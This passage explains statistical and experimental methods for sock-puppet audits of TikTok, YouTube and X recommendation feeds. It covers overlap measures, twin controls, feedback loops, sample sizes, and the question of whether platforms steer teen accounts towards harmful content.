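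Researchers can also use the Jaccard index to measure how much two feeds overlap. It is the number of videos that appear in both feeds divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one account sees videos A, B, C and D and another sees C, D, E and F, they share two of six videos, and the index is 2/6, or 0.33. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) found an average index of 0.58 between pairs of people who made the same search on the same day, equivalent to sharing about six results out of eight each. That study counted results by website, so two different New York Times articles would match. Counting individual pages would probably have given a lower figure.

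The Jaccard index ignores order. Researchers who care about order can add a measure such as Kendall's tau, which compares how two lists rank each pair of items and equals 1 if the rankings are identical.

The overlap between two feeds can show that they differ, but not how. Two accounts might have no videos in common even though half of each feed is about knitting. To find out whether "knitting_nora" gets more knitting videos than "nora_5518", researchers need to compare the share of each feed that is about knitting. They should also choose their main measure in advance, because each extra measure makes a chance difference more likely.

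### Deciding what counts

The definition of a label can considerably change the share of videos that receive it. Pecher and colleagues told a language model to label a video as supporting vaccination if it motivates people to get vaccinated, acknowledges adverse effects in specific cases, or says that vaccinated people can still catch covid. Another auditor might reasonably call some of those videos neutral. A broad definition affects a comparison between two arms less than it affects a single reported share, because it raises the count in both arms. It can still mislead if one arm gets more of the borderline videos.

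Auditors usually have several coders label the same videos and report how often they agree. When most videos are harmless, coders can agree often by chance alone. If two coders each call 10% of videos harmful at random, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two coders agreed on 90% of videos, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

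Kaplan and colleagues' four coders reached a kappa of 0.92 to 0.96 for cooking, fitness and sports betting. Those subjects are much easier to recognise than harm, and the coders judged each video's description, hashtags and other text, not the video itself.

Coders can agree closely and still share a bias. Suppose 5% of the videos in both arms are clearly harmful and another 10% are borderline. If coders who know which accounts are "vulnerable" call 60% of the borderline videos harmful in that arm and 40% in the other, they will label 11% and 9% of the videos harmful, even though the feeds are equally harmful. Researchers can easily prevent this by pooling the videos from all accounts, removing duplicates, shuffling the rest, and having coders label each video once without seeing which account received it.

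Software can label videos without information about which arm they came from, but it still makes errors. Kaplan and colleagues used ChatGPT to label videos, and it missed about a fifth of those that most of the human coders had classed as cooking. If software missed a fifth of the cooking videos in each of two arms, true shares of 30% and 20% would be measured as about 24% and 16%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 8. In this study, the labels also determined which videos the accounts watched, so the accounts presumably skipped some cooking videos they were supposed to finish, which would have given TikTok mixed signals.

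Software that classifies one set of posts well can also fail on another. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, an audit of X around the 2024 American election, ready-made classifiers performed poorly on political and polarising posts. The researchers therefore built their own classifier and checked it against 200 posts they had labelled by hand.

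### Why identical accounts drift apart

Random ranking, platform experiments and the steady arrival of new videos can all make twin accounts' feeds differ. Aarne points out that puppets running at the same time may still get different versions of TikTok's recommender. If a platform tests a new version on half its users, twins will get different versions half the time. Location matters too, because data centres may hold slightly different collections of videos.

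Carry-over can make accounts' feeds less alike or more alike. Many of Aarne's puppets shared a network address and had nearly identical browsers, so TikTok may have mistaken some of them for a single user. If twins influence each other this way, their feeds will look too similar, and the researcher will underestimate how much unrelated accounts differ by chance.

Carry-over may even come from other websites, since Google can follow visitors to many news sites through its analytics and advertising tools. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) tests whether this tracking affects YouTube's homepage. It uses six groups of logged-out puppets. Four groups visit news articles from outlets ranging from the extreme left to the extreme right, one visits articles that fact-checkers have flagged as misinformation, and a control group visits none. Each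 puppet first watches a sports video, because YouTube recommends nothing on the homepage until a user has watched something. The puppets assigned articles then visit 20 a day for five days, and the researchers record the homepage after each round. They run the experiment in Chrome, which allows tracking by default, and in Brave, which blocks it.

The first results come from 100 puppets and concern only misinformation. Software compared the text of each recommended video with false claims collected by fact-checkers and scored their similarity, with a maximum score of 1. After the puppets had visited the articles, the average score rose by 0.0134 in Chrome and did not rise in Brave. This is weak evidence that reading elsewhere can affect YouTube's recommendations. Chouaki and colleagues give no margin of error and no separate figure for the control group. A video that debunks a false claim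 may also score as high as one that promotes it.

The most troublesome source of divergence is early chance variation that reinforces itself. The simplest Pólya urn shows how large the effect can be. The urn starts with one red ball, representing knitting videos, and one black ball, representing everything else. Each step draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The extra ball represents the recommender's response to a video that the script has finished.

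The chance of drawing red twice in a row is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of drawing black twice is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After three draws, the chances of getting 0, 1, 2 or 3 reds are all 1/4. This pattern continues because each sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)! / (*n* + 1)!, where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. There are *n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so the chance of getting *k* reds is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. After 200 draws, every total from 0 to 200 reds is equally likely.

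If twin accounts worked like this, their shares of knitting videos would differ by about 33 percentage points on average, and by 50 points or more in about a quarter of pairs. If each video were an independent coin toss, the average gap after 200 videos would be only 4 points. The mix in each urn also settles as the balls accumulate. The first few videos may therefore have determined the mix in a feed that has looked stable for days, and running the account for longer wouldn't reveal whether its name affected that mix.

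Real recommenders are less extreme, and auditors can weaken the feedback by having accounts do less. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used 120 accounts on X that did not interact with the posts they saw, partly to avoid such loops. But this kind of audit can't detect effects that appear only after an account starts interacting with posts.

### Where twin controls come from

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), an influential early use of twin controls, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues measured how much of the difference between people's Google results was due to personalisation. They recruited 200 people with Google accounts to run a set of searches. Whenever one of them ran a search, two nearly empty accounts ran the same search at the same moment. Differences between the two empty accounts' results measured the noise. On average, a real user's result was 11.7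 percentage points more likely to differ from an empty account's than the two empty accounts' results were to differ from each other.

Hannak and colleagues also removed as much noise as they could by sending every search to the same Google server and running matching searches simultaneously. They found carry-over too, meaning that one search affected the results of the next. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters" got results about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after 10 minutes, so the researchers waited 11 minutes between searches.

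They then created accounts that differed in one trait. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), the paper's extended version, describes a gender test with a male account, a female account, one registered as "other", and a second female account as the twin. The accounts ran 120 searches a day for 30 days. Another test used registered ages from 15 to 65. Only location and being logged in changed the results by more than the noise, while gender and age did not. These findings date from 2012 and 2013 and concern search results, which tend to vary less from person to person than recommendations do.

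The same study shows why researchers must compare twins using the same measure they use to compare the experimental arms. Two identical browsers received almost the same set of Google results, with an average Jaccard index of 0.998, but the order differed more, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88. Without a twin, a researcher comparing the order of results could have mistaken this difference for personalisation.

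Twin accounts are harder to keep identical in a video feed than in search. They can make the same searches whatever results they get, but they can watch only the videos the platform shows them, so their viewing histories soon diverge. To give accounts the same history, Kaplan and colleagues recorded the viewing data that the TikTok app sent from one account, altered it to look as if it came from four new accounts, and sent it again. They then requested the next 200 videos for each account without reporting any viewing, so that the measurement wouldn't change the feed. All four copies received far more cooking videos than accounts with no history, and the differences between the copies and the original were within the margin of error. That margin is wide. At the 99% confidence level they used, it would be about 9 points either side for a share of 40% in 200 videos.

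### When the method changes the answer

Audits of the same platform often disagree. Sometimes the platform has changed, as Mosnar and colleagues found when they reran TikTok audits three years later, but the auditors' methods can also cause the disagreement.

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand tested this by changing one feature of an audit at a time in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (2024), the published version of their 2023 study. Each puppet watched 32 training videos, either popular or obscure, and then a single "seed" video on a different subject. From there it followed YouTube's recommendations ten steps deep. The researchers compared crawls with different set-ups and subtracted the differences they found between crawls with the same set-up.

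The seed video had a larger effect than the 32 training videos combined. Changing the seed video shifted the average popularity of recommended videos by 1.5 million to 2.9 million views, while changing the training videos shifted it by 0.8 million to 1.8 million. In an audit of usernames, one stray video watched just before the measurement could easily have a larger effect than the username.

The results also depended on how many steps of recommendations the audit followed. Recommendations averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6 million at the tenth. An auditor who stopped early might conclude that YouTube favours popular videos, while one who continued might conclude that it leads users towards obscure ones. Clearing the watch history also changed the recommendations. Logging in, watching more of each training video, and clicking on links instead of loading their addresses made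 no significant difference.

Those last results offer limited reassurance because the researchers had only four crawls for each set-up. When they compared watching half of each video with watching a quarter, the 95% confidence interval for the effect extended to 1.5 million views, as large as one of the seed effects. The YouTube study that used counterfactual bots did find a difference between logged-in accounts and logged-out browsers.

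Chandio and colleagues suggest that two earlier audits may have reached opposite conclusions about YouTube's political leaning because they used different methods. The audits differed in how they maintained accounts, how much of each video they watched, and which seeds they chose. Judging by Chandio and colleagues' own results, the choice of seeds is a more likely cause than the watch time.

### Why 800 videos can be worth 38

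Videos in one feed share a history, so 4 accounts with 200 videos each don't supply 800 independent observations. Statisticians measure how alike an account's videos are with the within-account correlation, which is 0 if videos from one account are no more alike than videos from different accounts, and 1 if each account sees only one kind. If knitting makes up 20% of feeds on average, even a correlation of 0.1 means individual accounts' long-run shares have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. A Pólya urn that starts with nine balls produces a correlation of 0.1, and the two-ball urn produces 0.33.

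Researchers calculate how many independent videos the data are equivalent to by dividing the total number of videos by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of videos per account and *r* is the correlation between videos from the same account. With 800 videos, 200 per account, and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the data are equivalent to about 38 independent videos.

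| Accounts | Videos per account | Total videos | Worth in independent videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 38 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 40 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 73 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 276 |

Collecting ten times as many videos from the same four accounts barely increases the effective sample size, but collecting the original 800 videos from 40 accounts instead makes it seven times as large.

The strength of the evidence for a difference between feeds depends on how correlated the videos within each account are. In one of Kaplan and colleagues' tests, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feeds of two accounts that kept watching them and 16% of the feeds of two that began to skip them. The researchers treated the 400 videos shown to each pair of accounts as independent, and on that assumption a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a million times. With a within-account correlation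 of 0.1, it would arise about three times in ten. Nobody knows the actual correlation, and it may be lower here because the accounts started with copied histories. At 0.01, the probability would be about 1 in 200.

Repeating an experiment with new accounts gives more reliable evidence. In 15 runs, Kaplan and colleagues compared skipping videos with marking them "Not Interested". Marking them worked significantly better in 10 runs and about as well as skipping in the other five. The significance tests within each run have the same weakness, but the runs used separate accounts.

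### How many accounts an arm needs

The safest approach is to calculate one number for each account, such as its share of knitting videos, and compare those numbers. The size of audit required then depends on how the gap between the arms compares with the ordinary spread among accounts in the same arm. If *d* is the gap divided by the standard deviation of that spread, each arm needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*² accounts.

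The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The middle column below assumes that accounts' shares have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Gap in standard deviations | Example | Accounts per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% against 30% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 20% against 25% | 63 |
| 0.25 | 20% against 22.5% | 251 |

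Small audits miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. With four accounts in each arm, a gap has to exceed about 1.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, even if the researchers know the standard deviation in advance. If the true gap is 0.5 standard deviations, the audit will miss it about nine times in ten. When it does find a significant gap, that gap will be at least about 2.8 times the true size.

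*Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) recommends choosing the sample size in advance and testing the whole design by simulation. For a username audit, researchers could simulate accounts as urns, give one group a slightly different starting mix, and count how often the planned analysis detects the difference.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits* comes closest to the necessary scale, with 1,120 accounts. Its researchers wrote 14 personas, each a fixed description of a person's background and politics, which a language model used to select what an account would like or follow. Each persona had 80 accounts, in four groups of 20. One group kept the persona's own details, the second changed the location, the third changed the birth date, and the fourth changed the gender suggested by the display name. The audit didn't test usernames because X assigned them.

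The researchers calculated daily rates for each account and allowed for the correlation between days. They measured how much more of six kinds of content, such as toxic or political posts, each account saw in X's recommended feed than in its chronological one. Across all personas, an earlier birth date increased the extra toxic content by 0.8 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.031. This was one of two significant results in 18 tests, where chance alone would produce about one. Neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The gender suggested by the display name had no significant effect on anything.

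Averages can hide effects that point in opposite directions for different personas. When the researchers analysed each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Combined tests also suggested that the effects of these traits on X differ between personas. But with 20 accounts in a group, a comparison within one persona can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Many of the 26 are therefore probably flukes or overestimates, and the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

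## Does the recommender steer the account, or the script steer the recommender?

A sock puppet that likes every dieting video signals an interest in dieting, so a feed that then fills with dieting videos is little evidence of steering. To show steering, researchers need to know what the feed would have contained if the recommender had only matched the interests the account signaled. Few audits include that comparison. The most careful one, on YouTube, found that following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than real users chose for themselves. TikTok's feeds clearly respond to what a script does, but it is still unclear whether they go beyond the interests the script signals.

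### What the script asked for

Suppose 2% of the videos shown to new accounts are about dieting, and one in ten of those promotes something dangerous, such as fasting for days. A script likes every dieting video, mild or dangerous, and after an hour dieting makes up 40% of the feed. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Dieting videos in the feed | Dangerous videos among those | Dangerous videos in the feed |
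|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| After an hour, same mix | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| After an hour, darker mix | 40% | 50% | 20% |

With the same mix of dieting videos, dangerous videos become 20 times as common, even though the recommender has responded only to an interest in dieting. With the darker mix, they become 100 times as common, because the interest in dieting multiplies them by 20 and the change in the kind of dieting video multiplies them by another 5. The factor of 5 is better evidence that the recommender steers the account, because the script never preferred dangerous videos to mild ones. Readers can't separate the two factors if a report gives only the last column.

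A single account could end up with a darker mix by chance. It might be shown two dangerous videos early on, like both and get more of the same, as in the urn example. But other accounts would drift towards mild videos in the same way, so the average share of dangerous videos across many accounts should stay near 10%. If that average rises, something other than chance is responsible.

It is harder to say whether the rise from 2% to 40% goes beyond what the user asked for. Someone who likes every dieting video may want nothing else, or may be happy with 2%. A like doesn't show how many such videos the user wants, so researchers who call the rise excessive are judging that for themselves.

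### When behaviour carries the effect of a name

Two accounts that run the same script behave differently once their feeds differ. Suppose fitness videos make up 3% of the first 100 videos shown to "gym_greta" and 2% of those shown to "greta_4471", and that the username caused the difference. The script likes every fitness video, and the share grows by half with each further batch of 100. After five more batches, the shares are about 23% and 15%. The gap has grown from 1 percentage point to almost 8, although the recommender responded to both accounts' likes in the same way.

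In one sense the name caused the whole 8-point gap, since the feeds would have stayed level without it. But its direct effect was 1 point, and the script's likes added the other 7. An auditor who reports 8 points has measured the combined effect of the name and the script, and the gap might have been only 1 point with a script that liked nothing. The same is true of a birth date.

Comparing only accounts that liked the same number of videos would hide part of the name's effect, because the extra likes are one of its results. It could also create a false difference. A "gym" account with few likes was probably pushed away from fitness by chance, while a plain account with the same number was not, so the two would no longer be comparable. It is safer to compare first screens, or to use a script that acts at fixed positions in the feed whatever appears there.

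### Accounts that never react

Researchers can also keep behaviour out of the comparison by having accounts only load their timelines once they are set up. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* did this on X during the 2024 American election. Thirty of its 120 accounts followed nobody, thirty followed ten left-leaning news outlets and four Democratic politicians or party groups, thirty followed the right-leaning and Republican equivalents, and thirty followed a balanced mix. From 2 October to 19 November, software loaded each For You timeline four times a day and saved 9.79 million posts. It never liked, replied to or followed anything, partly because left- and right-leaning accounts might have reacted differently to their recommendations, making them hard to compare.

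A list of follows is still a request, but it stays the same throughout the test. The researchers looked at posts by authors whom the accounts didn't follow, which made up 56% to 62% of the timelines of accounts that followed someone. For each author they calculated an exposure score *E*, the number of appearances per 1,000 posts, with more weight for posts near the top. They then compared, say, the left-leaning accounts with the balanced ones:

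amplification = (*E* for left-leaning accounts + 1) / (*E* for balanced accounts + 1) − 1.

An author with a score of 5 in the left-leaning timelines and 2 in the balanced ones has an amplification of (5 + 1)/(2 + 1) − 1, or 100%. Adding 1 to each score avoids division by zero when an author never appears in the balanced timelines. Both partisan groups saw authors on their own side more and authors on the other side less. This is expected given whom they followed, and the formula can't show whether X skewed their timelines more than those follows would explain.

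The accounts that followed nobody had only picked, at random, the three interests X requires at sign-up, yet their timelines leaned to the right. They had made no political request that could explain the lean, but the recommender wasn't necessarily steering them. The most popular political posts on X that autumn may have come mostly from the right, and a recommender that ranked posts purely by popularity would then have produced the same lean.

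(The researchers also gave the accounts random birth dates between 1990 and 1999. Anyone with the data could therefore check whether registered age made a difference, though only among people in their mid-twenties to mid-thirties.)

### A hundred thousand trained browsers

Other audits first give their puppets a viewing history that suggests a particular taste, then test how the recommender responds. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated browsers by having each watch 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds per video.

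To place a video on this scale, the researchers found people who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing (*L*) and right-wing (*R*) figures those people followed. The video's slant is (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*). If the people who shared it followed 30 right-wing figures and 10 left-wing ones, the slant is 20/40, or 0.5, which counts as "right". A slant of 0.6 or more is "very right".

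After the training, the researchers recorded each browser's YouTube homepage. The table shows how many recommendations matched what the two most partisan groups had watched.

| Trained on | First recommendation, same category | First recommendation, same side | First eight, same category | First eight, same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 58.0% | 77% | 33.6% | 57.2% |
| Very right | 65.5% | 81.7% | 48.0% | 68.7% |

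These puppets had watched only videos in their category, so a recommender that copied their viewing would have scored 100% throughout. YouTube recommended videos with the same politics mixed with other videos, perhaps because it also puts news and popular videos on everyone's homepage.

Although the very-right figures are higher, the first recommendation doesn't show that YouTube responds more strongly to very-right training. Browsers trained on centrist videos got a very-right first recommendation 24.1% of the time, so very-right training added about 41 points. Left and very-left videos together made up only about 25% of the centrist browsers' first recommendations, so very-left training added at least 32 points and possibly more than 41. Across the first eight recommendations, however, Haroon and colleagues found that very-right browsers differed more from centrist ones than very-left browsers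 did.

A second test comes closer to measuring how much the recommender steers. Each browser opened one of the training videos and then kept playing whatever YouTube lined up next, a rule that did not itself favour extreme videos. The recommendations became only slightly more extreme along the way. A growing share came from channels that researchers had classed as problematic, such as those promoting QAnon or the alt-right, and the growth was largest for the very-right browsers.

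That share never exceeded 2.5%, yet 36% of the puppets received at least one such recommendation. The figures are compatible because each puppet watched about 54 videos during testing. If each video had a 0.8% chance of coming from a problematic channel, about 35% of puppets would see at least one.

The growth is slight evidence of steering, since the browsers did nothing to request a change. But steering may not explain all of it. The training videos came from politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists, so a chain that started from one of them might reach more fringe channels just by moving out into the rest of YouTube.

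None of the browsers signed in, because Google requires phone verification for each account. They had no username, registered age or account tenure, so the audit isolates watch history unusually well. But the results may not fully apply to people who sign in, since the counterfactual-bot study found that YouTube responds differently to their watch histories.

### Rewatching sad videos

The scripts in the TikTok audits of mental-health content signalled interest much more strongly. For Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), more than 30 automated accounts in Kenya and the United States posed as 13-year-olds and rewatched videos about despair. People operated three more accounts by hand, one each in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. Amnesty International reported that after five to six hours, almost half the videos were about mental health. Accounts that showed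 no interest in the subject saw far less of it.

That comparison shows that the script caused most of the increase. It also shows how far TikTok will let a 13-year-old's feed concentrate on one painful subject. But rewatching sad videos is in effect a request for more of them, and only some of the accounts made that request, so comparing them with the others can't show that TikTok went beyond it. The week-long experiment by Jamie and colleagues has the same limit, because its accounts differed in how long they watched such videos.

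The French accounts in Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) offer a better hint that the recommender steers the account, because the videos seem to have gone beyond what the accounts had shown interest in. The accounts signalled an interest in sadness or mental-health struggles, and depressive videos followed in less than an hour. Within three to four hours, they were also seeing videos that romanticised suicide and some that gave information about methods.

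The change could still have come from the script. If an account rewatches every sad video and a few of them mention suicide, its rewatches also signal interest in videos about suicide. Researchers could test this with another group of accounts that rewatch sad videos but skip any that mention suicide. If suicide videos became more common in that group's feeds as well, TikTok's recommender would be linking sad videos to suicide videos even though the accounts had not rewatched any that mentioned suicide.

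### The Looks Trap

The organisation behind the "loseweight" experiment, since renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm, ran a TikTok audit in 2026 called *The Looks Trap*. It concerns "looksmaxxing", an online trend in which young men try to improve their appearance, sometimes through starvation diets, unregulated drugs or hitting their own facial bones. Faisal (2026) reports in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts* that researchers opened six accounts registered as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland and used each for two hours. They analysed 6,781 recommended posts.

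In the second hour, seven in ten posts were about body image or looksmaxxing, and one in four broke TikTok's safety rules. Recommendations about suicide and self-harm were 19 times as common as in the first hour. According to Faisal, the Center concluded that the algorithm itself caused the escalation.

The 19-fold rise doesn't establish that, because the accounts' behaviour changed as well. The Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page, reports that the rise came after researchers "simulated worsening body anxiety". Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) lists four kinds of video that the researchers paused on and liked: ordinary fitness videos, general looksmaxxing videos, videos of harmful practices such as starvation diets, and videos about suicide and self-harm. It also reports that the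 recommendations worsened once the researchers engaged with the darker material. So both the time the account had been in use and the videos the researchers engaged with differed between the first and second hours.

The published figures also suggest that the accounts saw fewer posts in the second hour than in the first. One rule-breaking post every 29 seconds on each of six accounts comes to about 745 in the second hour. If those were a quarter of all posts, the accounts saw about 3,000 posts in that hour, compared with 3,800 in the first. Presumably the researchers paused more often as more of the feed matched their themes. If the 19-fold figure counts posts, the share of the feed about suicide and self-harm must have risen about 24-fold.

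The Center could have kept some accounts on the first hour's script for both hours to separate the effect of time from that of behaviour. Suppose those accounts went from 2 self-harm posts to 6, while accounts that switched to the darker script went from 2 to 38. Continued use of the milder script would then explain 4 of the 36 additional posts, and the switch would explain the other 32.

Some of the audit's other results are less open to this objection. One account received a post about suicide or self-harm within five minutes, or roughly its first 50 posts. If this was the account's first such post, earlier likes of self-harm material can't explain it. The recommender may have been responding to an interest in appearance, or it might show such a post to any new account. All six accounts posed as anxious boys, so the audit has no comparison group without that interest. Five minutes is also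 the fastest time among the six accounts, not a typical one.

Three of the six accounts fell into what the researchers called a rabbit hole of suicide and self-harm content towards the end, while one never saw such a post. If all six had the same script, small early differences may have determined how much of this content each account saw.

TikTok disputes the findings. Its spokesperson, Mahsau Cullinane, told reporters that the experiment didn't reflect how teenagers typically use the app, and pointed to the safety features on teenagers' accounts and the keyword filters available to parents. TikTok also objected that six simulated accounts can't represent every teenager's experience. These are fair objections to any estimate of what teenagers usually see, but they are much weaker against the finding that TikTok recommended such posts to accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which one account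 would be enough to show.

### Copying a real person, then letting go

To measure steering directly, researchers need to compare the same user with and without the user's own choices. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., final version 2024) presents a way to do this.

The researchers began with the recorded watch histories of real YouTube users. For each user, several bots watched the same videos from the first part of the history in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then continued with the videos the real user went on to watch. The others picked only from YouTube's recommendations, by a fixed rule such as always taking the next suggested video or choosing at random from the sidebar or homepage. The researchers compared how partisan the bots' viewing was from that point on.

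Suppose 60% of the videos that a user went on to watch were highly partisan, against 40% for a bot that followed the recommendations. The recommender alone would then have led to less partisan viewing than the user's choices, by 20 percentage points. If the figures were reversed, the recommender would have been pulling the user towards partisan videos. (Both figures are invented.)

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users did. The difference was largest for users who watched the most partisan content. In a related experiment, bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos. Whatever their earlier history, the sidebar stopped reflecting their old preference after about 30 videos. The homepage changed more gradually.

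This fits what Haroon and colleagues found. YouTube can recommend mostly right-wing videos to someone who watches them and still moderate that person's viewing, if the recommended mix is milder than what they would choose themselves.

The comparison measures how blindly accepting recommendations differs from choosing among everything on YouTube. It can't show what people would watch if YouTube had no recommender, because the real user whose viewing the bot copies may have found some of those videos through recommendations. An average can also hide a minority of users whom the recommendations do lead towards extreme videos. And the experiment was about politics, so we can't infer from it what YouTube recommends to a depressed 13-year-old.

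This experiment would be difficult to repeat on TikTok. A YouTube bot can open any video that the real user watched, but a TikTok user mostly watches what the feed supplies and decides only how long to stay. A bot that tried to continue a real teenager's session would soon find different videos in its feed. Kaplan and colleagues' technique of copying viewing data between accounts could give TikTok bots the same starting history, but researchers would still need a way to reproduce the person's later choices.

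### Asking for less

If a recommender pushed a topic on people regardless of their wishes, telling it to stop should have little effect. Liu and colleagues tested this on YouTube in August 2022. Each of their puppets first watched videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, militant atheism, the American political left or the political right. Videos on that topic then appeared on the puppet's homepage, but never filled more than half of it.

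The puppets then tried to remove the topic from their recommendations, each by repeating a single method. Some watched politically neutral news. Some disliked videos they had already watched, and others deleted those videos from their history. The rest waited for a recommendation on the topic and then clicked "Not interested", clicked "Don't recommend channel", or opened the video and disliked it. The control puppets only reloaded the homepage, to test whether the topic would fade without any of these actions.

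Users can remove most unwanted recommendations from their YouTube homepage if they press the right button. "Not interested" worked best. It significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics and removed 88% of the unwanted ones on average. With a reduction of that size, a topic that filled half of a homepage would drop to about 6%.

No method significantly reduced the topic's presence in the recommendations beside a playing video, but the 40 training videos hadn't had much effect there to begin with. Those recommendations seem to depend mainly on the video being played.

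The button may work less well for real users than it did for the puppets. In a survey of 300 American adults, Liu and colleagues found that 44% didn't know it existed. About 83% of the others, or fewer than half of everyone surveyed, had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at only 3.42 out of 5. A puppet clicks every time it finds a video on the topic, whereas a person may give up after a click or two if the topic appears again.

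### Harm on request

A platform may fail in its duty to minors even when it recommends content based on their own behaviour, just as a shop breaks the law by selling alcohol to a 13-year-old who asks for it. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, and it makes no exception for content that a minor has lingered on.

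Pixel Magazine reports that TikTok prohibits content about suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and dangerous activities, and the company says it also interrupts repetitive viewing of some looksmaxxing videos. So TikTok has accepted that a feed shouldn't always follow the user's behaviour. If a quarter of the posts in the second hour of the test in *The Looks Trap* broke TikTok's rules, its safeguards failed in that test, whether the recommender or the script was steering the feed.

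An insistent script is also reasonable for this kind of test, because a teenager in distress may well linger on one bleak video after another, and a safety system ought to work for that teenager as well as for a typical one. But researchers who use such a script should say they tested how the platform responds to an extreme request. Claims that an algorithm seeks out children's weaknesses need a comparison like Hosseinmardi and colleagues', or at least a group of accounts that never asked for the harmful material.

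The remedies also differ. If TikTok's feed only follows what teenagers watch, the company could remove more of the prohibited videos and limit how much of a minor's feed one subject can fill. If the recommender moves teenagers from videos about sadness to videos about suicide on its own, TikTok would also have to change which subjects its model has learned to connect.

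## Do the findings hold for real people, and for how long?

Test accounts can show that a platform will recommend something to an account that behaves in a certain way, but not how many real users receive it. Studies of real people's accounts support some sock-puppet findings and qualify others. The findings may also become outdated quickly. When researchers reran audits of TikTok about three years later, they reached different conclusions about which actions matter most. None of this research compares real users by username, so if names affect test accounts, it is unknown whether they also affect real people's feeds.

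### What one account can establish

Platforms often object that test accounts don't behave like real users, as TikTok did after the "loseweight" experiment. Meta called a study of Instagram's teen accounts "misleading, dangerously speculative" after the researchers' accounts received sexual content and posts about self-harm (Fortune, 2026).

How much the objection matters depends on the claim. One clear case is enough to support the claim that this can happen to such an account, but a claim about what teenagers typically see depends on how many teenagers behave like the test account.

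In 2021, for instance, the staff of the American senator Richard Blumenthal opened an Instagram account registered to a 13-year-old girl and followed several pages about dieting and eating disorders. Instagram almost immediately recommended more extreme ones. The staff didn't need a second account for comparison to show that Instagram promoted such pages. *Instagram admits that it promoted pro-eating disorder content to teens* (Dawson, 2021) reports that the company acknowledged failing to remove such pages and promoting some of them.

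A sock-puppet audit can measure how often accounts that follow a script receive a kind of content, but estimating how many real users receive it also requires data on how many of them behave like the script. In an invented example, a script lingers on every sad video, and 90% of the accounts that run it receive videos about suicide. If 2% of real teenagers behave like the script, and 1% of the rest receive such videos anyway, the overall rate is 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.8%. Using 90% as the rate for all teenagers would overstate it by a factor of 32. But in a population of a million teenagers, 18,000 of those who behave like the script would still receive the videos.

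Saffari and Pierri describe their TikTok results as upper bounds on what the algorithm can serve to accounts that follow simple engagement rules, not as estimates of what real users see. The warning is sensible, but a real user's feed can be worse than a test account's.

Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on a sealed company document. TikTok found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles without breaking its rules, and that almost 10% broke them. In Amnesty International's 2023 audit and in Jamie and colleagues' experiment, mental-health videos made up just under half of the most affected feeds. The categories aren't the same,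 and one teenager's feed can't show how common such feeds are, but this account's behaviour was that of a real user.

The document also reveals a possible confound in audits from that period. For up to a year, TikTok kept 10% of American users, including Nasca, on an older version of its algorithm that lacked new measures against floods of harmful content. Android Authority (2026) dates this test to 2022, the year of the "loseweight" report. If the test was still running during that report's experiment and included new accounts, there was an 18% chance that exactly one of the two American accounts got the older version. That could have made their feeds differ considerably, regardless of their usernames.

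### Real histories with scripted viewing

Running a script on real people's accounts can make an audit more realistic. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023) did this in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, the nine-day YouTube study in which search results hardly differed between signed-in accounts and private windows.

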